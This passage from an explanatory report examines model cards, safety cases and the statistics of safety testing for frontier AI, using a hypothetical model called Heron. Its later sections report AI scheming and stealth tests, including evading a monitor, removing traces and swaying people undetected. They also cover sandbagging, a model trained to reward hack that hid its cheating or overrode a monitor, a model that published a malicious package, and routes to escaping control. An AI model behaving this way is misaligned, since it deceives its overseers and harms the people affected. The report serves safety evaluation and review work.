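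Anthropic next tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, both in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in control of a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies to customers' use. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks have both defensive and offensive uses) more often than any other model compared, and it refused malicious requests least often. The two results are presumably connected, since a model that is more willing to help security researchers may also be more willing to help people posing as them.

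For another test, which involved planning a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant of the model with reduced safety training. This makes sense for measuring the model's abilities, because refusals would hide them. But it means that one card contains results for several systems, and a customer who wants to know how the product will behave has to check which system produced each result.

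Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), emphasizes alignment more. Opus 5.5 had the best scores yet on an automated audit that runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. These results help reviewers decide how much access to give the model. Anthropic concedes that the testing "still has limits", and a record score on its own test cannot show how serious those limits are.

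### An OpenAI card and a Google card

OpenAI also compares each new model with an older one. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a short companion to the system card, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio alone does not show how many flags either model received, since a fall from 1,000 to 500 and a fall from 10 to 5 would both be "half as many".

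In the full card, OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's. If monitors have become worse at noticing bad behaviour, they may raise fewer flags even when the model behaves no better. The decline in monitorability may be too small to explain why the number of flags halved, but a reader who saw only that number would not know to consider it. OpenAI deserves some credit for putting this unwelcome result among the card's main points. It also discusses how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the alignment tests can show. OpenAI has extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which directly affects customers because their agents' actions are now monitored.

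Google's cards are much closer to the original form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, has headings for training data, hardware, software, distribution, known limitations and acceptable use. But for hardware, software, the processing of training data and acceptable use, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For acceptable use, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a customer has to open at least three cards to find out what uses Google permits.

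Some of this is reasonable, because the new model is based on the previous one and a description of the same hardware doesn't need repeating. Referring to the older card is less reasonable for known limitations, because further training can change them. For 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind lists hallucinations (confident statements that are false), occasional slowness and uneven knowledge of recent events, then refers to the older card for more. Both cards, dated 21 July and 13 August, state in the same words that Google has "recently strengthened" its frontier safety measures, so readers can't tell whether it did so once or twice.

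Google publishes so many model cards that some copying is unsurprising. The Gemini section of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 dated between February and early November 2026. Google also publishes some of its most important safety reasoning outside the cards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* for Gemini 3 Pro sets out "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company takes protective measures. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Anthropic includes the equivalent findings in its card, with the other test results.

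In 2025, critics complained that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave too little detail. A Google spokesperson said that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family", Fortune reported. One critic replied that versions adapted for tasks such as coding can behave very differently from the original model. Critics made similar complaints about Meta's card for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

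Cards still differ greatly in length. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called an OpenAI card "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. But length is a poor measure of a card's quality. The single sentence about Astra's lower monitorability is more useful to a safety reviewer than several pages on tests that the model passed easily.

### How complete the cards are

Most studies of completeness look at Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of its model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined 100 cards and rated how fully each covered a set of topics. Over 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 60% listed out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model produces a particular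 output.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating cards automatically, reports a field-by-field analysis of another collection. Cards for language models made up 88% of the model cards in that collection and were the least complete. The fields for safety considerations, ethical considerations and performance metrics contributed almost nothing to the model cards' scores.

The two studies seem to disagree about performance reporting. *AI Transparency Atlas* found evaluation metrics on nearly every card, while *AdaQE-CG* found that they contributed hardly anything. The studies used different collections and scoring methods, and a card that names a benchmark without giving useful results could score well under one method and badly under another. Neither figure should be taken as the rate for the whole field.

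Studies agree that developers document technical details better than safety and responsibility. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that, consistently across tasks and subject areas, technical information was covered best, usage and evaluation less well, and governance least, with gaps in areas such as incident reporting and notes on uncertainty. Engineers can often copy a model's architecture from a configuration file, but writing about uncertainty requires someone to think about what the tests missed.

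The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), used a program's score instead of human judgement. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. The study analysed 97,940 scored records for models on Hugging Face, using categories from OWASP, a software security organisation. Every record had all the required fields, but the average for metadata was only 40%, with almost no variation. The quality of a model's card correlated closely with the overall score (0.888, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Part of this correlation arises because the card counts towards the overall score, but the result does suggest that the card accounts for much of the difference between well-documented and poorly documented models.

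A bad card can still score high on any of these measures. Heron's developer could fill in every field but report the March test result as if it applied to the model it began selling in June. An automated check would mark the card complete, even though an auditor who compared the version numbers would see that it was misleading.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) compared frontier developers' system cards and found that they used different sections, metrics and risk categories, which made comparison "exceedingly difficult". Most cards concentrated on the model and left out the software around it, including controls on who can log in, how many requests they can make and what records the company keeps. Heron's three-strikes rule is one such control, and the 2% would mean something quite different without it. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that the public now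 relies partly on these documents to hold a model's developer to account, even when outsiders cannot see the evidence that mattered most to the release decision.

People who write model cards often know that the cards are incomplete. The teams in Section 1 that copied old answers or deleted questions already had a full set of headings, so adding more headings is unlikely to help much. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) proposes nudging writers and making their statements traceable. For Heron, traceability could mean linking the 2% figure to the test log and to checkpoint 7, so that anyone who changed the checkpoint would see that the figure needed rechecking. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how different groups of readers interpret and use cards to later research.

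### Results without a pass mark

A more basic criticism of cards is that they list results without stating what result would have stopped the release. Even a complete and accurate card can have this fault. Mitchell and colleagues included "decision thresholds" among their fields, but they meant the cut-offs a classifier uses, such as the 0.5 used for the smile detector's results. The card has no entry for a threshold the model had to meet before release, which is understandable because Mitchell and colleagues expected a separate review to have approved the model already.

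Some parts of the Opus 5.5 card are better than this. They test the model against two thresholds, CB-2 and a sustained doubling of research speed, and meeting either would have had consequences under Anthropic's policy. The summary of the harmlessness and agent tests has no such thresholds. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as the fact that safeguards were off during the test, but the summary doesn't include a refusal rate that would have been unacceptable.

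The existing standards have also become less precise. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. There is a case for this change, because when models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer distinguish a worrying model from a very worrying one, so a pass mark is useless. thezvi, reviewing the Opus 5 card in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests had reached this point and that Anthropic was now "going on vibes". An overall judgement may well be more accurate than an outdated threshold, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

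Defenders of cards reply that a common form lets people compare models and catch problems that the developer has missed or played down. There is some evidence for this, since the criticism of the autonomy tests came from an outside reader of the company's card. Readers can also follow a company's conclusions over time. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. In September, the Opus 5.5 card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The ratings may not be directly comparable, because the first describes a particular model and the second is an overall assessment, but the change gives readers something specific to ask about.

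The reply works less well for comparisons between companies, because their cards don't share a common form. It also fails to answer the criticism, because a comparison with the previous model shows whether things got worse, but not whether they are acceptable. If Heron's failure rate rises by one percentage point with each new version, the developer can truthfully describe it in every card as "slightly higher than the previous version". After four releases the rate will have gone from 2% to 6% without the developer ever having to justify a rate of 6%.

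Developers could easily fix much of this by printing the limit beside the result, with the date they set it. Heron's card might state that in January, before any testing, the company set a maximum failure rate of 5%, and that in March it measured 2%. The card would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty, because four failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. When the looser classifier let through 20 of the 200 requests, or 10%, readers of the card could see that the product no longer met the company's own standard. A developer could still choose a generous limit, but the choice would be public, and customers could ask why 5% was safe enough. Cards currently have no field for explaining that choice.

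## How a safety case argues that a system is safe enough

A model card can list a limit such as Heron's 5%, but whoever writes a safety case has to justify it. They break the main conclusion into smaller claims that people can check, then look for the claims most likely to be wrong.

### Building the case step by step

Suppose Heron's developer writes its safety case in June, just before sales begin. The developer first has to define what the case covers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the whole "macrosystem", meaning the models, the other software and the people needed to run it safely. Heron's macrosystem consists of checkpoint 9, its classifier, the three-strikes rule, the identity checks and the staff who run them. Heron will be offered through an API to businesses that pass the identity checks, and the case is valid for twelve months.

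Next, the author states which outcomes are unacceptable and how unlikely they must be. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe over the deployment period, where a catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. For a system deployed for a year, that allows 10,000 times as much risk as the one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both figures were only illustrations, but a case that easily meets one limit could fall far short of the other, so it helps to check the limit before reading the argument. Clymer and colleagues also recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes. International aviation already does this with a grid that combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood.

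Heron's developer chooses the 0.1% limit and applies it to cyber-attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its top-level claim is that selling this version of Heron to verified businesses for twelve months has less than a 0.1% chance of making such an attack possible. The author splits this claim into five subclaims:

- Nobody can steal Heron's weights and run it without the safeguards.
- An attacker cannot open more than two accounts.
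- An account rarely gives a useful answer to a malicious request before the company suspends it.
- The few useful answers an attacker might collect are not enough for a billion-dollar attack.
- Heron cannot carry out such an attack by itself while working for a customer.

The author then attaches evidence to each subclaim. A security audit supports the claim about the weights, and hired investigators try to register fake companies to test the limit on accounts. The evidence doesn't support the claim that an attacker would rarely get a useful answer, because the loosened classifier lets through 10% of the test requests. In the worst case, an attacker with two accounts would have about a 47% chance of getting one.

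So the engineers tighten the classifier and train it on more Swahili. In a new test of 2,000 requests, the classifier lets through about 1% in each language, and the attacker's chance of getting a useful answer drops to about 6%. But if a hundred attackers try, about six will still get one. The case therefore also needs evidence about how much damage someone could do with a useful answer or two.

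The author also has to write down the argument's assumptions so that other people can notice when one stops being true. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. If the system improves by more than that, the developer must prepare a new case.

A safety case may even use assumptions that its authors know to be false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that every malicious request to Heron had the same 2% chance of success was such a simplification, but it turned out not to be true enough, because attackers writing in Swahili succeeded ten times as often.

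Once the case is drafted, the author and other people search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. One defeater is that an attacker who steals an honest customer's password doesn't need to open an account. Another is that an attacker could split a job into requests that each look harmless, so the classifier never blocks anything. The developer can respond by adding evidence, changing the system (for example, by requiring a second login step) or narrowing the claim. Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to look for harm that several parts of a system could cause together, even if each part seems safe alone.

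Some risk will remain after all this, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The test in British safety regulation is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may accept what remains if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this principle can help with AI. They point out that risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a negligible probability of the end of humanity seems to produce an infinite risk. The principle moves attention to what the developer could still do, but it is hard to say what cost would be out of proportion when the possible harm has no limit.

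### Two notations for the same argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), in which an argument connects each claim to the evidence or smaller claims beneath it. In words, one part of Heron's case would look like this:

- Claim: An account rarely gives a useful answer to a malicious request before the company suspends it.
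- Argument: The classifier lets through about 1% of malicious requests, and three blocked requests end the account, so the chance is about 3% per account. The test requests resemble real ones because experienced hackers wrote them and knew how the classifier worked.
- Evidence: The log of 2,000 test requests sent to checkpoint 9 in June.

The other common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of flow chart. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain strategies for breaking a goal down. "Solutions" at the bottom refer to evidence. In GSN, Heron's case starts with the goal of keeping the risk below 0.1%. The strategy beneath it is to argue separately about each way Heron could contribute to a major attack, followed by the five subclaims as smaller goals. The goal about useful answers leads to a solution that refers to the June log. Notes at the side record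 the model version, the type of customer and the assumptions.

The notations differ most in what comes directly above the evidence. CAE requires an argument there, so the author has to explain why the hackers' requests are a fair test. In GSN, a goal can lead straight to a solution, so the author has to remember to explain this elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues consider such explanations a core part of any safety case, and they criticise a published CAE template in which only evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attacks. GSN is still well established. According to evidence from 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. Both kinds of diagram can help a reviewer find a missing step, but they can't show how skilled the hackers were.

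### How doubts add up

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims in Heron's case. The argument works only if all five are true. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%. If the five subclaims together establish the top-level claim, that claim is therefore at least 75% likely, however the subclaims depend on each other. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if they are independent, and 95% if they can only be true or false together.

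The chance that all the subclaims are true falls as a case adds more of them. With 20 subclaims at 95% each, it is about 36% if they are independent and could be as low as zero if they are not. To be 99.9% sure of Heron's conclusion however its five subclaims depend on one another, the reviewer would have to be 99.98% sure of each, and nobody is likely to know enough about an identity check to be that sure.

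These figures mean that there could be up to a 25% chance that the argument depends on something false, not that Heron has a 25% chance of enabling a billion-dollar attack. Selling Heron might still be safe for a reason that isn't in the case, such as a lack of interest from capable attackers. But a decision-maker wouldn't have good grounds for believing the risk was below 0.1%.

Clymer and colleagues let the writers of a safety case assign a probability to each box in the diagram and combine them into an overall estimate, which can look more exact than it is. The 95% is usually somebody's judgement, and two reviewers might say 80% and 99% after reading the same audit. The calculation also leaves out any risk the writers forgot. Heron's total would have been just as high before anyone thought of stolen passwords. Ordinary mistakes can also make several subclaims fail together. For example,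 if the testers recorded the wrong checkpoint, the evidence for three of Heron's subclaims could be invalid. The figures are probably more useful for finding the weakest subclaim than for deciding whether to release the model.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Heron's subclaims need different kinds of argument. Clymer and colleagues group safety arguments by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe.

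In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Heron's developer might argue this way about attacks that Heron carries out by itself. A red team (people who play attackers) lists the ways Heron could attack. The team then designs proxy tasks, such as taking over a small test network. These are easier or safer than a real attack, and Heron would have to pass them if it could manage a real one. Engineers train Heron on human demonstrations of these tasks, and it still fails.

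The author must then also argue that the training was good enough to bring out the ability if Heron had it, that Heron will not gain the ability during the twelve months, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues think the last claim could be hard to justify, because outsiders may build better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). A developer might respond that such improvements will be small, or that it will watch for them and reassess the model.

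Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Heron already gave useful help on 31% of malicious requests with its classifier off, so its developer can't argue that Heron is unable to help people write malicious code.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may have dangerous abilities but claims that measures outside it will prevent the harm.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. But good behaviour in tests may not continue after release. Thousands of users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Testers may also miss rare inputs that make the model behave terribly, and somebody will eventually enter one. Worse, a model might behave well only because it is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave.

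To deal with these problems, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could either show that the model isn't faking its good behaviour or examine its internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as safe. They expect both to need fundamental research advances. Their remaining group of arguments, deference, would apply to still more powerful systems. Humans would rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had already proved trustworthy, much as regulators now rely on human experts.

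"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The paper also predicts that developers will begin with inability arguments, then move through control and trustworthiness to deference as systems become more powerful. If this is right, good safety cases will become harder to write as systems become more dangerous.

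### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. An outside team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, later examined the argument in detail in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

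The top-level claim is that Gemini, when deployed internally, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that Gemini's goals are good, which would be harder. It argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. It then claims that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

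To support the first half, Google DeepMind compares the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, Google DeepMind appeals to expert consensus. It considers three ways a model might do damage: sabotaging code, research or people's decisions.

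The second half depends on tests with proxy tasks. Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, act on it and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor wouldn't detect it. The other three covered strategic rule-breaking over a long task, patterns of oversight and influencing a person's decision. Eleven others measured situational awareness. In nine, the model had to realise that it couldn't complete a task without changing a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in logs.

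Gemini performed poorly on the strongest tests of covert action, and Google DeepMind judged its stealth to be below human level. Gemini also failed the situational awareness tests. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. It also listed several defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong, including that the tests were too specific or that better scaffolding would later improve the results.

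A case with two alternative routes to its conclusion can be stronger than either route alone. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the necessary awareness. If these doubts are independent, there is a 4% chance that it has both abilities, and the reviewer can be 96% sure of the conclusion. But if Gemini recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its failures would show very little about either ability. If the doubts are linked in this way, the reviewer's confidence could be as low as 80%.

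### What the outside reviewers found

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly and releasing its tests, and found the case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. They then went through the case claim by claim. When they weighed test evidence, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

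| Claim | Support offered | Judgement of Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Comparison with supervised employees | An intuitive analogy with too little evidence |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert writing | Shows that awareness matters, not that this level is the right threshold |
| The stealth tests reflect real scheming | Five tests | Moderate support |
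| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Test results and a few human scores | Moderate support |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | The stealth tests and their results | Weak support |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Eleven tests | Weak support |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Test results | Moderate support |
| Gemini lacks sufficient awareness | The awareness tests and their results | Weak support |

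The evidence was better for what Gemini did in the tests than for what it would be unable to do in real use. Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven awareness tests as about three different ones, since nine repeated the same idea. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools, rather than because it lacked awareness. Barrett and colleagues found only two of the stealth tests really informative, the ones on removing traces and evading a monitor. The test on influencing decisions counted slightly against the claim of inability, because models swayed people undetected between 35% and 56% of the time.

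The reviewers considered giving numbers for the strength of the evidence but decided against it because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to treat as independent. They found the exercise useful for thinking about the evidence from different angles, but couldn't do much with its outputs.

The reviewers also found the system and the setting poorly defined. Google DeepMind tested the model itself, but a deployed agent would also have memory, tools and instructions from its surroundings. A model may not need much situational awareness of its own if someone puts the relevant facts in its prompt. Several steps that each look harmless may also add up to a harmful action without any single step needing much stealth. "Internal deployment" could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android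 and Chrome. The paper also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

Barrett and colleagues challenged the comparison with employees by looking for severe harm that had occurred under ordinary oversight and without great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example.

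Both examples were accidents and Google DeepMind's paper is about scheming, but its top-level claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. A scheming model might also be able to make a damaging change look like an honest mistake, which would take much less stealth than the most skilled human saboteur has. The examples show that the employee comparison needs more evidence than Google DeepMind gave, although they don't show that Gemini could disguise damage this way.

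Another objection is that Google DeepMind presents the case as an inability argument when it is partly a control argument. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability argument has to hold even without oversight. But the model needs exceptional stealth only because people are watching it, and without effective monitoring, a clumsy saboteur might succeed too. Test results alone therefore can't support the conclusion. The company must also show that oversight of the model is at least as good as oversight of employees.

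There are reasons to doubt that oversight of AI agents will be adequate, and Google DeepMind itself lists several of them. AI agents can work faster than people and have more opportunities to do harm, while reviewers may face far more code than they can read carefully. Companies also save money by supervising less. Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting the safety claim to settings with specified oversight, and no longer relying on the case wherever that oversight is missing. This seems the best solution, because a company can much more easily check whether its monitors are running than whether a model has hidden abilities.

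The review also has limits. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind. It deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is good practice for reviewers but not a neutral starting point. It also applied the standard for a deployment decision, even though it couldn't tell whether the case had supported one or was only research. The case largely succeeded as research, because outsiders could identify exactly which claims they doubted, but it left too much unproven to justify giving a model access to important company systems.

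### Whether a case should shape the model

Barrett and colleagues noticed a problem with the four-month limit. A case like Google DeepMind's depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but developers are working to add many of them, because an agent is more useful if it understands its situation or can plan. The argument may therefore stop being true as developers improve the model.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticize safety cases for frontier AI more broadly. They say that most of them justify a finished model, whereas in older industries the case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, although manufacturers also test the engines by firing birds at them. On this view, a developer that trains a model and then reports finding nothing wrong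 has done only part of the work.

The criticism also weakens one argument for using safety cases at all. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both recommend them partly because other dangerous industries use them, but that precedent gives much less support if AI developers leave out much of what those industries do. Developers also risk producing documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

To show the alternative, Feakins and colleagues outline a GSN case with the top-level goal that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: a model that hides its real goals, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the case needs arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, the developer might start by removing dangerous information from the training data. Since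 it can't remove everything, it would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further measures for the requests that still succeed. Finally, someone would have to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

With this approach, Heron's developer might have started a safety case before training and removed most of the malicious code from the data. Suppose Heron's success rate on malicious requests without the classifier had then been 3% instead of 31%. The looser classifier would have weakened the argument far less, because Heron would usually have been unable to answer the requests that got through.

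The researchers under criticism had already considered using safety cases before deployment. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but said that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues went further, suggesting that development teams use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide which safeguards to add, and that senior managers use one before starting a training run. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (not the work by Clymer's team), presents safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and leaves questions of method and implementation open.

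Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the institute's authors discuss development but think they say too little about it. They also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. Separate cases may still be useful, because a company has to decide whether to start training before it can know what the finished model will do. It could write a case for that decision and carry its assumptions and unresolved doubts into the next case, which would keep the stages connected.

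OpenAI's rule that every research job with agents needs an approved safety case partly answers the York criticism, because approvers can now stop or change a job before it produces a model. But a job that is safe to run in its sandbox may still produce a model that is hard to use safely outside it. To answer the criticism fully, OpenAI would also have to explain how the choice of data and training method affects the risk of using the model later.

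That is harder for a language model than for an aircraft. Engineers can often calculate how a stronger wing will behave, while AI developers may not discover the effect of a training choice until they test the model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for AI, and their example is only an outline and doesn't cover a real model. They argue well for starting earlier, but they haven't shown that doing so would produce a convincing case. For now, developers who follow their advice will still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

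## How test results become claims about risk

One subclaim in Heron's safety case is that Heron cannot carry out a billion-dollar cyber-attack by itself. Suppose the red team has Heron try 300 times to take over a small test network, and Heron fails every time. The developer needs several more assumptions to conclude from this that the risk is low.

### From a score to a claim

The developer has to assume that the testers brought out the best Heron could do. A record of how Heron's results changed during testing would help check this assumption. If Heron was still getting further into the network with each new tool on the last day, the testers stopped too early.

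The developer also has to assume that the test resembles real use. The test network may be easier to take over than a company's, because no security staff are watching it, or harder, because it has no employees who reuse their passwords. One check is whether other models that took over the test network also did well against real companies that had agreed to be attacked. If they did, the test probably measures something relevant.

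Another assumption is that Heron didn't behave differently because it recognised the test. The last is that the team tested the same version that is on sale. Developers often break this assumption for practical reasons. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that when Anthropic reviews a model before giving it to staff, most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints, and concedes that any remedy would probably be expensive.

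If all four assumptions hold, the developer knows that Heron rarely takes over a network like this one. The risk also depends on how often Heron will get the chance and how much damage one success would do. A 1% success rate may be tolerable in a model that ten researchers use under supervision, but not in one that runs unattended for a thousand companies.

### How much a clean result can show

Even if the assumptions hold, the testers may have been lucky. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

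If a model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row with no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually use the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For Heron's 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. With 10,000 clean tests, it falls to 0.03%. At that rate, a model that people use ten million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. The true number might be zero, but 10,000 tests aren't enough to distinguish zero from 3,000. To support a failure rate of one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean tests, and that rate would still allow ten failures a day.

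A program can send a model three million short questions, but running that many long tests may take too long to be useful. If each test takes two hours, three million of them take six million hours. Running 1,000 copies of the model around the clock would take 250 days, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

The bound also gets worse if the tests resemble each other. Suppose a team writes 100 requests and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all the versions of a request alike, the team has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%. Similarly, if engineers find a failure, train the model on it and run the same tests again, a clean second run shows that they fixed that failure, but the tests no longer represent the requests they haven't thought of.

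Anthropic's own evaluations show how easily an ordinary test can miss a rare but serious failure. thezvi cites 141,006 occasions on which a model had internet access that its testers hadn't intended, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding nothing. The rate would surely differ between models and tasks, so it can't be used to predict anything about the next model.

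### When the model recognises the test

This arithmetic holds only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises none of the tests, 10,000 tests will produce about ten failures, and the chance of a clean result is less than one in 20,000. If it recognises 99% of them, only 100 tests measure its real behaviour, and the chance of a clean result is about 90%. After a clean result, the developer would report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, although the model fails in 0.1% of real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little.

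*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more consistently than its researchers believe, and concedes that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. Models could also sandbag, and could do so for benign or sinister reasons and get the same low score. A model reluctant to be dishonest may do badly on a test of how well it can deceive, while another might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

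Anthropic researchers showed this effect directly by training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. According to thezvi, the trained model cheated more than the original snapshot on a programming test called ImpossibleCode. When the researchers presented the same test as a check for reward hacking, the trained model cheated significantly less, and it often said in its reasoning that the evaluation called for not cheating. The new description did not significantly change the original snapshot's behavior. When the researchers told the trained model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor.

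The experiment shows that training for high scores can produce a model whose good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because the researchers deliberately gave this model the habit and told it about the test instead of leaving it to guess.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. During one of the evaluations with accidental internet access, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the model had recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but it "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". More realistic tests give developers better evidence, but they may also give a model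 more reason to suspect that a real situation is a test.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic explains in section 2 of its August 2026 Risk Report how it uses its evidence to reach a conclusion about misalignment. The section mainly covers Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2.

Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and if it could influence the model's output. A model can therefore be misaligned during one task and not during another, and the misalignment may not be visible. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs on a wide enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. "Severe" misalignment could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning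 the training data of later models or escaping from the company's control.

In slightly simplified form, Anthropic makes these claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present in a pervasive form.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
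5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
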